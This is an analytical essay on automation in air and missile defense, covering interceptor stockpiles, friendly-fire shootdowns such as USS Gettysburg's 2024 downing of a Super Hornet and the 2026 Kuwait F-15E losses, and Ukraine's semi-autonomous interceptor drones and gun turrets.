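Faster decisions can also save interceptors. Fetter and Wright calculate that if Israel fired two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor had a 55 to 60 percent chance of hitting. At 58 percent, firing two at each missile stops 82 percent of missiles and takes 200 interceptors for every 100 missiles. If the crew instead fires one, checks the result and fires again only after a miss, it stops the same 82 percent with an average of 142 interceptors. This works only if there is time for the second shot, and ten seconds spent approving the first could use up that time. Software that fires and assesses faster might therefore make a stockpile last about 40 percent longer without improving the interceptors.

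Israel's layers already work partly this way, with Arrow 2 or David's Sling taking a second shot at missiles that Arrow 3 has missed. A saving of this size would not have made up for the rate at which Israel used interceptors. A security official told Calcalist that Israel today fires interceptors it ordered two or three years ago. In September 2026, Boaz Levy, chairman of the company that makes Arrow, still described constant pressure on supplies, with production lines running around the clock (Eichner, 2026, *‘I’ll never sleep soundly’*).

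### Lasers

Israel's Iron Beam, which entered service alongside Iron Dome, destroys short-range rockets and drones with a laser, so it has no interceptors to run out of. The New Arab says it is not suited to stopping ballistic missiles. Israel reportedly sent a laser and an Iron Dome to the UAE, according to Breaking Defense.

Enough drones could still saturate the laser, because it has to hold its beam on one target until the target fails. If that takes five seconds, and turning to the next drone takes two, one laser can destroy eight or nine drones a minute in clear weather, so most of a salvo of 30 arriving within that minute would get past. The case for automatic fire is stronger for the laser than for Arrow, because a two-second wait for approval of each shot would cut the number to six or seven, and a wasted shot costs almost nothing. Hitting a friendly aircraft would still be just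 as serious. It is not publicly known whether Israeli or Emirati soldiers operate the laser in the UAE, or whether a person has to approve each shot.

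## Friendly aircraft shot down during salvos, 2024 to 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet rigged as a tanker, just after its two crew members ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, which the tanker had refueled shortly before. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi cruise missiles.

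The Navy released its 152-page investigation report a year later. It is heavily redacted, and the public has far less data than it got about USS Vincennes, but the report probably explains more about a decision to fire than anything else the Navy has released on the Red Sea. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The summary does not mention equipment, although the full report describes a good deal of it as broken.

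### How two jets became cruise missiles

Gettysburg was the air defense commander for Truman's strike group, so its captain, Justin Hodges, was responsible for protecting the carrier and its escorts from air attack. But according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew did not help plan that night's strikes on Yemen. Air Force Times reports that the air wing's briefing on air defense did not reach every unit involved. One strike group official told investigators he would have liked a group training voyage "longer than two days."

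The Houthis answered the strikes sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt the incoming weapons. This surprised Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns. More friendly jets were now flying defensive patrols than he had planned for, while missiles were heading for the ships.

His crew had several ways to tell the jets from the missiles, and nearly all of them failed.

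Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have identified the aircraft as friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains the check in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* (2025), which he wrote from unnamed sources before the Navy published its report. The ship automatically sends an encrypted query before any missile launch, and the weapon system will not fire at a target that has given the correct reply. But Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. Sometimes old replies stayed on the screen, and sometimes the encrypted ones did not appear. Crew members had not properly reported these failures up the chain of command, and according to TWZ, the operators on watch did not know the system was not working.

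Link 16 offered another check, because each aircraft on the network regularly transmits its own position and identity. The network was down that evening from around 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. If those times use the same clock as the rest of the investigation, it had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired. Investigators still listed a problem with the position messages among the ship's deficiencies. Eyer gives two explanations, that the tanker was not transmitting on Link 16 and that software on the cruiser was holding up such messages. Either would have looked the same to the crew, because the tanker's message would have been missing in both cases.

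Gettysburg's crew also had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar while its helicopter landed, and coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane overhead could have filled the gap, but its own radar was not working properly. According to Eyer, an operator on the cruiser had received a correct IFF reply from the tanker before the helicopter landed. When the ship's radar found the tanker again afterward, somebody labeled it a "vampire", meaning an incoming hostile missile. The correct identification evidently did not carry over to the new track.

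By then people aboard Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Some radio messages during the jets' return had gone unacknowledged. The system had tagged the two Super Hornets as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and anyone who thought the carrier's jets had all landed had little reason to suspect that an "unknown" aircraft was one of them. A jet about to land also descends toward the carrier, as an attacking missile might, although it flies much slower. The public accounts do not include the speeds shown on the crew's screens.

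Hodges decided to fire. The tanker's crew watched the launch and at first thought the target was a drone. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned toward them.

"Are you seeing this?" the pilot asked. His weapon systems officer was watching it too, and they ejected.

### Almost five minutes

The staff on the carrier could have stopped Gettysburg from firing, because a strike group commander, or the battle watch captain standing in, can cancel any subordinate's engagement. At 11:25 p.m. Zulu time, as the cruiser was firing, the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what people had been calling a cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

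Investigators found that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement. People called for a ceasefire, but the calls went ignored or unheard. Eyer writes that at least one person on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to be heard over the noise.

If the tanker was 10 km away and the missile averaged 900 m/s, the flight took about 11 seconds, so an order would have had to come very quickly to save the jet. But the crew of the other jet put the second launch about a minute after the first, so an order within that minute could have prevented it. An order after five minutes could only have protected jets that Gettysburg had not yet fired at, including a third Super Hornet that the cruiser had also targeted.

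Published accounts give different times for the shootdown. Air Force Times puts the two launches at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Zulu time (UTC) on 21 December, or about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen, which is three hours ahead. TWZ puts the shootdown shortly before 2 a.m. local time, and Eyer puts it at around 3 a.m. Both are off by roughly half an hour, unless the ships were keeping a different local time.

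The arrival dates are also inconsistent. Air Force Times says that Truman reached the Red Sea ten days before the incident, which would be 11 December, and that Gettysburg arrived four days after Truman, on 18 December. Four days after 11 December is the 15th. TWZ says the shootdown came just seven days after the strike group arrived. That would put Truman's arrival on 14 December, which fits Gettysburg arriving four days later on the 18th, so the ten-day figure is probably the mistake. Hodges's crew therefore had three days to rejoin the group before the shootdown.

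### Which faults were the machines' and which were people's

| Step | Equipment | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | Replies missing or out of date | Did not properly report the faults; the watch did not know |
| Link 16 | Outages, and a problem with position messages | Assumed the network was working |
| Radar | The E-2D's radar had problems | Reduced the ship's coverage to land a helicopter |
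| Counting the jets | No fault reported | Believed that all had landed |
| Deciding to fire | The ship's systems had the jets as "unknown" | The captain ordered the shots |
| Stopping | No fault reported | Gave no order for almost five minutes |

A senior Navy surface officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF software fault was "across the board", not limited to Gettysburg, and that the Navy had worked with its contractors to fix it. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. The system's age does not explain the problem, since TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* had described Gettysburg's Aegis as one of the most modern in service after a major upgrade.

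Eyer writes that the Aegis program delivered to the ship tended to hold up three kinds of message: encrypted IFF replies, Link 16 positions and reports from the electronic warfare operators. He says one of those operators recognized the tanker from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck. He also says engineers at Naval Sea Systems Command had known about the electronic warfare fault since 2021, but nobody had told the ship about any of the three faults. The Navy's later release supports his account of the IFF and position messages, but it does not settle whether engineers knew about the faults and kept quiet.

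An identification friend or foe (IFF) fault that the crew doesn't know about is much more dangerous than a dead screen. On a hypothetical night, 50 friendly flights and 10 hostile missiles approach a ship. If IFF misses 2 percent of friendly replies, one friendly flight and all ten missiles are silent, so 91 percent of the silent tracks are hostile. If a software fault raises the miss rate to 20 percent, ten friendly flights are silent and only half of the silent tracks are hostile. The crew can question every silent track if it knows about the fault, but otherwise it will keep treating silence as strong evidence that a track is hostile.

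The orders in force probably made this worse. Eyer says the group was under "Air Warning Red", in which the defending ships are supposed to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly." Under that rule, a ship could fire on a jet simply because it had failed to identify it. The rule is reasonable when IFF and Link 16 work, because a friendly jet can then be identified in two ways. On Gettysburg, both could fail for the same jet at the same time.

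Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the captain. Task & Purpose quotes them as writing that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" but "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". They found that he had lost track of the situation and that the team in his combat information center could not help him regain it. They thought he was in a position to understand and address the equipment faults and his crew's weaknesses. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not speaking up and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

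This seems partly fair. Over 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting, by the Navy's count, and many presumably had the same IFF fault. Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet, so the fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. But other ships may never have faced a helicopter landing, a struggling radar plane and returning jets within the same few minutes, and the Navy does not routinely publish near misses. The comparison shows that crews could usually work around the fault, but it is weaker evidence that another captain would have done so that night.

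Hodges left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while Eyer says Hodges left in a normal change of command and was not fired. In the Navy, "relieved" can mean replaced, so both may be correct. The Navy has withheld any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, accepted some blame. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and training.

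The investigation treats the launch as Hodges's own decision, so a person chose to engage these targets. For most Red Sea engagements, it is still unclear whether a person or software made that choice. The published accounts do not identify the Aegis mode, but it would be odd to describe the launch as his decision if software had initiated it under a rule he had set hours earlier.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

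In the next known case, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. Some accounts date the incident to 1 March because it was still late evening in Washington. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said the same day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

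Many people took "air defenses" to mean a missile battery on the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported on 5 March that the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, and linked the incident to the debate in Washington over fully automated weapons. It also noted, as a problem for this theory, that Patriots in the Gulf are mainly there to stop ballistic missiles, which look very different from an F-15 on radar.

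By then there was already better evidence that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the jets. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 3 March, citing three people familiar with initial reports, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. The Journal's sources said that one pilot had fired three missiles (The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026)). People familiar with the episode also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

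The damage fits this account. Images appear to show one F-15E falling with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested hits from behind by heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads. A Patriot interceptor would not fit that description well.

If the Journal is right, a pilot picked the targets and launched the missiles, so automatic fire is hardly an issue. Nobody has explained why the pilot fired. The former pilot said the normal procedure is to query the other aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes back, to fly close enough to look at it. Even an aircraft with its IFF off is not a legitimate target unless it behaves in a hostile way. Both types of jet carry IFF, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*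 (2026), but it is not known whether the F-15Es had theirs on or whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried them.

A video that appeared online a few days later seems to show the F/A-18 attacking at least one F-15E from within visual range, close enough that the pilot could probably have recognized it. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) stressed that nobody had confirmed the footage. TWZ called an engagement this close "bizarre" and thought a mistake at long range would be easier to believe. Some commentators wondered whether the pilot knew he was shooting at a U.S. aircraft, but there is no public evidence that he did.

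Fear may have contributed. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and a source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar showed jets flying toward them. Kuwait's defense ministry said it had "confronted a number of hostile aerial targets" around dawn. With three separate missiles, the pilot would have had at least two chances to reconsider after the first launch, though the time between shots is not public and may have been only seconds.

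Neither government is known to have published any findings. CENTCOM and Kuwait did not at first identify the F-15Es' base or the unit that fired (Jennings, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still relied on unnamed sources for the incident. Those sources also said that one of the pilots ejected again about a month later, after a surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran. The Congressional Research Service's list *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, updated in the autumn, attributes the three losses to friendly fire and cites only CENTCOM. The best available explanation is that a Kuwaiti pilot shot down the jets, but it still rests on anonymous accounts of early reports.

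### Hessen, a Ukrainian F-16 and the Strait of Hormuz

Three other incidents involve the same confusion, with much thinner evidence.

In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, newly arrived in the Red Sea for the European Union's escort mission, fired two SM-2 missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea. By German accounts, the drone was not identifying itself as friendly, and no ally claimed it when the ship asked before firing. A defense ministry spokesman said it became clear only afterward that the drone was not hostile. The crew's check seems to have been sensible, but the Reaper may have been on a separate American mission that the forces Hessen asked knew nothing about.

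Six months later, on 26 August 2024, Ukraine lost one of its first F-16s during a Russian attack with more than 200 missiles and drones. The pilot, Oleksii Mes, was killed. Ukraine's General Staff said it lost contact with him as he approached another target. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, wrote in a post that a Ukrainian Patriot had shot him down because units had failed to coordinate. The air force commander accused her of spreading claims to discredit the military. President Zelensky dismissed him the day after her post but did not publicly link this to the crash. No official finding on the cause is known to be public, so the Patriot claim remains an allegation. If a Patriot did shoot down the F-16, there is no indication of whether the battery was in automatic mode.

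In the most recent case, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, and a drone boat rescued the pilot. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the leading theory was that another American F-16 had shot it down. Iran had been firing drones and cruise missiles at ships in the hours before. The second pilot may have been aiming at a cruise missile without realizing he had locked on to the other jet.

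Some evidence suggests that Iran did not shoot down the F-16. *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz* (Hürriyet Daily News), citing CNN, reports that US intelligence detected no flashes on the ground from an Iranian launch, and that intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking who was responsible. But the first American assessments had blamed Iran, and President Trump said that the jet might have had a mechanical problem. An Iranian news agency credited Iran's air defenses, while Iran's military called it American friendly fire (Bickerton, 2026, *US F-16 crashes near Iran*). CENTCOM has said only that it is investigating.

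In IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026), an unnamed US official said that defending the ships means flying close to the drones and missiles, "so it's hard to tell what's what," and that near misses with friendly fire are common in the strait. The same problem could have affected Mes's last flight, since a jet chasing a cruise missile flies low and fast, right beside a target that other defenders are trying to shoot down.

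### When the person approving the shot has the wrong data

None of these incidents is known to have involved automatic fire. In the two best documented, a captain probably ordered one shot and a pilot probably fired the other. People seem to have approved most of the shots at targets that could have been aircraft, so most of the mistakes would be theirs even if their judgment was good. The incidents therefore don't show that people make more mistakes than software would.

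Requiring a person to approve each shot is a weak safeguard unless that person has information the software lacks. If faulty data labeled 20 friendly aircraft as hostile over a long campaign, an officer who checked each one with another ship and caught three in four mistakes would allow five bad shots. An officer who looked only at the same label on the same screen might catch two that happened to look odd and allow 18. In both cases, the records would show that a person had approved every launch.

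Hodges was close to the second situation, although better information was available. People on the carrier and the jets' crews could tell that the jets were friendly. If Eyer is right, two operators on the cruiser had also identified the tanker correctly. Somebody on the carrier must have known how many of its jets were still in the air. Asking by radio could have corrected the belief that they had all landed, without relying on IFF, Link 16 or radar. It is not public how many seconds Hodges had or whether anyone asked.

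A separate check does not always prevent friendly fire. Hessen's crew asked other forces and got a misleadingly incomplete answer. If the video from Kuwait is genuine, the F/A-18 pilot fired even though he could have checked the target by sight, which no software fault could affect.

The strongest protection for the Super Hornets should have been an automatic block on firing at any aircraft that returns a correct IFF reply. Such a block works in every mode, even if a tired or frightened captain orders the shot. But Gettysburg's weapon system never received a reply, so the block could not work, and the crew had no clear warning that replies were going missing. A display that marked IFF as unreliable would not have identified the jets, but it would have shown Hodges that the lack of a reply meant very little, which was probably the most useful thing he could have learned before he fired.

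Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired at it. The reason is not public. Someone may have recognized the mistake, or the jet may have moved out of danger before anyone gave the order to fire.

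## Ukraine, 2025 and 2026: interceptor drones that steer themselves

Before Russia's buildup began in the summer of 2024, Ukraine's Air Force was reporting about 400 attack drones a month. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300, up from 1,900 a month the year before, and close to 20 percent hit something, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025). The monthly total peaked at nearly 7,500 in May 2026, researcher Kyle Glen says in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). That month DroneXL's *Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026) described waves approaching 1,000 drones a night.

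Russia's drone launches fell below 5,000 in July 2026 as it shifted production to jet-powered models, which are harder to build. Launches then rose again. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counts 6,421 drones in November from the Air Force's daily reports, 7 percent more than in October. The largest attack that month had 707.

Ukraine had too few missiles for numbers like these, and its gun teams had reached their limits. The teams tied up about 50,000 people, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, and Russia responded by flying Shaheds at up to 13,000 feet (4,000 meters), beyond machine-gun range. RUSI also describes 75 drones attacking a Patriot system one after another. The defenders shot down 73, or 97 percent, but the Patriot was still damaged.

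Interceptor drones were a cheaper defense. In the summer of 2024, Ukrainian pilots began hunting slow Russian reconnaissance aircraft with FPV drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Ordinary FPVs climbed too slowly to catch Shaheds reliably, so manufacturers built faster ones. The best known is the Sting, a four-rotor drone that the company Wild Hornets makes for around $2,000. In January 2026 Ukraine destroyed 1,704 Shaheds, 70 percent of them with interceptor drones, according to figures from The Economist cited by DroneXL (2026).

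### Flying one by hand

An interceptor crew has three or four people, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026). A technician prepares the drone, an engineer fits the warhead, a navigator follows the target on radar, and a pilot flies the drone. A drone like the Sting can take off within a minute of being placed on its launch pad. The pilot then has about ten minutes to do everything, according to one pilot in ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026).

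Radar only gets the pilot to the right part of the sky. In a night chase described in Vibe 107.6's *Meet the underground squad*, the navigator calls out that the Shahed is at 360 meters and the interceptor at 700. They both then search the thermal image for the white speck of the Shahed's hot engine. The navigator sees it first, and the pilot swings in behind. A Sting flying at 340 km/h gains 43 meters a second on a Shahed flying at 185 km/h, so it closes the last kilometer between them in 23 seconds. The pilot tries to set off the warhead in the Shahed's nose, because a drone that is only knocked off course can explode on the ground.

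Russia has made Shaheds harder to intercept. An interceptor commander with the call sign Varshava told Ukrainska Pravda that some now fly as low as 100 meters, where radar can miss them. Others carry a rear-facing camera and swerve when an interceptor approaches.

It also takes a good pilot. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, Bower and Martire (2026), two US soldiers, describe their course on the P1-SUN, an interceptor made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall. They joined 30 to 40 students who had just finished three weeks of FPV training, and nearly half the class failed the entry test, an obstacle course. They also found that only six to eight drones could fly in one area before their radio signals interfered with each other.

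That last limit matters a lot against a salvo. Suppose 30 Shaheds cross a 60 km sector together in a little over 19 minutes. A crew that needs ten minutes per interception can stop about two of them, so eight crews can stop 16 and the other 14 get through. A ninth crew may have no free radio channel.

Ukraine's size gives its defenders several chances to stop each drone. Shaheds often cross hundreds of kilometers of defended territory, and RUSI says the defenders thin out each salvo along the way. If each sector stops half of the drones that enter it, four sectors in a row stop 94 percent.

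In October 2025 Yuriy Kasianov, who had led a long-range drone team, told the Kyiv Independent that an effective defense with interceptors was impossible because each one needed an experienced operator, a team and a radar. *One critical shortage keeps Ukraine's interceptor drones from blocking out Russia's Shaheds*, the article that quoted him, described the interceptors of the time as more or less fully manual. Kasianov was right about what they needed, but too pessimistic about the result. By the spring of 2026 Ukraine was stopping up to about 95 percent of propeller-driven drones, and people were still flying most of the interceptors by hand. According to Wild Hornets' figures in *Ukrainian Drone Crew Sets New Record by Destroying 120 Russian Targets Overnight* (Litnarovych, 2026), Sting crews destroyed more than 300 targets in a day and a night during one of the largest attacks, in mid-May,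 and one unit destroyed 120 of them. That unit averaged one target every 12 minutes for 24 hours, so it very likely had several pilots.

### Software for the last kilometer

Automation began with terminal guidance, which software took over once a pilot had flown the interceptor close to the target.

New York Times reporter Maria Varenikova watched SkyFall test this on a replica Shahed in June 2026. JL (2026) reposts her report in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. The software found the replica long before the pilot could have and put a green square around it on his screen. He flew closer until he could make out its shape, ordered the software to follow it, and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button to strike.

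The pilot therefore approved the attack twice, once before the software took over and once at the end. He no longer had to keep a small moving target in the middle of a shaky picture, the skill that takes longest to learn. SkyFall says it trained the software on videos of more than 10,000 real interceptions, far more than it could have staged with replicas. The company can build 50,000 interceptors a month but has trouble finding enough skilled pilots.

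SkyFall counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds between November 2025 and June 2026, out of thousands of interceptions overall, or perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the total.

It is also only one company's count. Merops, an American interceptor from a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had reportedly shot down over 1,000 Shaheds (Khomenko and Frolova, *Secret Merops Counter-Drone System Behind 1,000 Shahed Kills in Ukraine*). It can fly autonomously or under a pilot's control, and nobody has published how many of those interceptions it completed autonomously. If even a tenth were, Merops alone would roughly match SkyFall's dozens. There is no public national total for AI-assisted interceptions.

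DroneXL (2026) gives Merops a hit rate of 95 percent "after the pilot guides it into visual range." If the pilot finds the target on only six flights in ten, only 57 percent of launches end in a hit. Terminal guidance does not help when the pilot finds no target. Ukrainska Pravda mentions a unit hunting reconnaissance drones, which launched the same interceptor 50 times, found nothing, and landed it each time.

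By November 2026 hand-flown and self-steering interceptors were in use side by side. A military intelligence crew said in *Мисливці за "Шахедами"*, a Ukrainian television report from 24 Канал, that it had one type of interceptor that the pilot flies and detonates himself and another that he only has to point at the target.

### A target chosen on a screen

Finding the target was the harder part to automate. MaXon Systems, a Kyiv startup, built a small fixed-wing interceptor that finds its own target and costs about $3,500. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) summarizes an interview in which the company's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, explained the steps.

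The operator presses one button, and the drone takes off, climbs to a set height and waits. The operator then selects a radar track on a screen and presses Start. The autopilot flies the drone to the target, using radio beacons and onboard sensors because Russia jams satellite navigation. On the final approach, software from an unnamed Dutch company finds the Shahed, follows it and steers the drone into it.

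The interceptor probably has to wait in the air because it is slow, pursuing at 200 to 250 km/h. Even at 250 km/h, it gains only 65 km/h on a Shahed and would need almost five minutes to close a 5 km gap. If it is launched early and waits ahead of the salvo, the Shahed flies toward it.

The two weak points are radar detection and bad weather. The operator can only select what the radar has found, so a Shahed hidden behind trees at 100 meters never appears on the screen. MaXon says it turned to full automation partly because piloted interceptors did much worse in poor weather. Varshava, the interceptor commander, thinks weather may limit automation too, and wants more crews and an all-weather drone first, "even if, at first, it is piloted." Both may have a point, because an autopilot can fly through cloud that would leave a pilot lost, but if the Dutch software relies on a camera, it still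 needs a clear view of the Shahed at the end.

In April 2026, Bower and Martire called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needed excellent radars, costly cameras and unreliable AI models. MaXon had a combat result within about two months, but its successes have been few and limited to one region. The objection about cost also remains, because the $3,500 price covers the drone but not the radar network that supports it.

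### What the 95 percent counts

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Next-generation interceptors* that the system automates 95 percent of "the full interception cycle", from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. The ministry did not say what unit the 95 percent is measured in, which affects what the figure means.

The 95 percent figure could be a share of flight time. If a flight lasts seven minutes and the operator spends 20 seconds choosing a target, software controls the drone for 95 percent of the flight. The figure could also be a share of tasks, though leaving one of the seven steps in the engagement sequence to a person gives 86 percent. Or it could be a share of interceptions. Defence Blog reports that the combat test showed "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor corrections by hand. But Solntsev claimed only several confirmed kills, and a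 figure of exactly 95 percent requires at least 20 interceptions. The test may have included practice runs, but more likely the number is an estimate of how much of the work the software does.

On any of these readings, the decision to attack is part of the remaining 5 percent. If MaXon let the software choose targets as well, the figure would rise by only five points, to 100, even though this would be the biggest change in the weapon.

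Headlines have blurred the division of work between operator and drone. Despite its title, UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* reports that an operator selects the target, orders the strike and can cancel it at any moment. The ministry and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* describe the same division. But these accounts all seem to come from MaXon, the ministry and Brave1, the government program that supported the company. No independent observer has described watching an operator use the system in combat.

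If the accounts are right, a human is in the loop because the operator chooses the target. The option to cancel is a second safeguard that works only if the operator is watching that particular drone and the radio link holds.

The software's recognition of the Shahed might be a useful third check. The operator chooses a radar track, which could be a friendly helicopter. When the interceptor arrives, the software looks for the shape of a Shahed, and ideally does not attack if it doesn't find one. The crew of USS Gettysburg badly needed this kind of separate information in 2024. But MaXon has not published how often its software mistakes something else for a Shahed. Bower and Martire warn that telling friendly drones apart is difficult where several crews' sectors overlap.

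Other interceptors may also be able to do much of this. Dagens reports that the defense ministry approved the JEDI Shahed Hunter, a four-rotor drone, in March 2026. According to officials, it takes its data from radar and can identify, follow and engage targets independently once in the air. How crews use it is not public.

### One operator, several interceptors

DroneXL asked in June what would happen to the human steps if hundreds of Shaheds arrived faster than operators could authorize attacks on them (DroneXL). Operators could probably keep up with propeller-driven drones. If choosing a target and pressing Start takes ten seconds, one operator can assign more than 110 interceptors in the 19 minutes that a salvo needs to cross a 60 km sector, compared with two for a pilot flying by hand. The launchers would run out of interceptors long before the operator fell behind.

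Supervision would suffer, because an operator with 40 interceptors in the air, each five minutes from its target, would have an average of 7.5 seconds to watch each one. He could still cancel any attack, but he would first have to notice that something was wrong with it.

Solntsev wants one operator to run several launch sites from tens or hundreds of kilometers away, much as one Patriot command post controls several launchers, but for now this is mostly a plan. Brave1 is supporting two approaches, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*. In the first, which is closer to use, one person controls several drones. In the second, the drones communicate with each other and coordinate their attacks.

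The military intelligence crew's operator told 24 Канал that he can already serve five or ten launch positions from anywhere with a good connection. He takes over whichever position needs him and flies one drone at a time. This saves the hours that pilots otherwise spend waiting in fields where no Shahed comes, but it does not let one person stop two Shaheds at once.

SkyFall is also testing interceptors that launch by themselves when radar detects an attack. Automating the launch would be fairly safe as long as a person still chose the targets, because a drone that takes off for a false alarm can come back. Launching a minute sooner matters because a target flying at 500 km/h covers more than 8 km in that time.

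### Gun turrets in Kyiv

Ukraine has also automated some of its machine guns. On 4 October 2026, President Zelensky said that at least 12 robotic turrets with .50-caliber guns were in place in Kyiv and eight more were planned for the surrounding region. The Air Force confirmed the next day that turrets had shot down jet-powered drones. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), Air Force reserve officer Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi explains that radar follows the drone, a camera with recognition software locates it more precisely, and a computer works out where the drone and the bullets will meet.

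A computer has the clearest advantage over a gunner here, because a drone flying at 600 km/h moves 167 meters in the second or so a bullet takes to reach it. Khrapchynskyi says the drone then flies into a cloud of shrapnel. That description fits cannons firing exploding shells better than .50-caliber machine guns, which normally fire solid bullets.

The turrets stand close to the power plants and other sites they protect, partly because drones often slow down and descend for the final attack. Each turret therefore covers a small area. It is unclear whether a person approves each burst. City officials have warned residents to stay away from windows while the turrets fire, mainly because of falling debris.

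### The jet-powered Gerans

Russia launched 180 jet-powered Gerans in all of 2025 and 1,400 between January and mid-June 2026, according to Militarnyi figures in Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026). *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, counted 1,500 in July and 2,500 in August before the month had ended. Owl Insight's total for November is 2,809. The Geran-4 can reach 500 km/h and the Geran-5 600 km/h.

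These drones can cut the time gun teams have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*. A Geran-5 is a little over three times as fast as the old Shahed, which by itself would cut a minute to about 18 seconds. The rest of the drop could come from the time needed to prepare the gun, which stays the same even though the drone arrives sooner. For example, if a team first notices a drone 4 km away and needs 18 seconds to get the gun ready, it then has a minute left against the old Shahed but only six seconds against the Geran-5.

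Most interceptor drones are too slow. The table adds speeds for Merops from Euromaidan Press' *US Army is deploying $3,000 drones to shoot down Shaheds* (2026) and for Zirka, a Ukrainian interceptor, from El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial* (2026).

| Interceptor | Top speed | Who steers at the end | Source for speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merops | Over 280 km/h | Software or pilot | Euromaidan Press |
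| MaXon | 300 km/h | Software | Defence Blog |
| Sting | 340 km/h | Pilot | Kyiv Post |
| Zirka, first version | Over 340 km/h | Software, with the pilot setting the speed | El Español |
| JEDI | Over 350 km/h | Software, by the ministry's account | Dagens |
| P1-SUN | Up to 450 km/h | Pilot or software | Kyiv Post |

None of these interceptors can catch a Geran-4 from behind when it is flying at full speed. MaXon's drone, the most automated of them, would fall another 56 meters behind every second.

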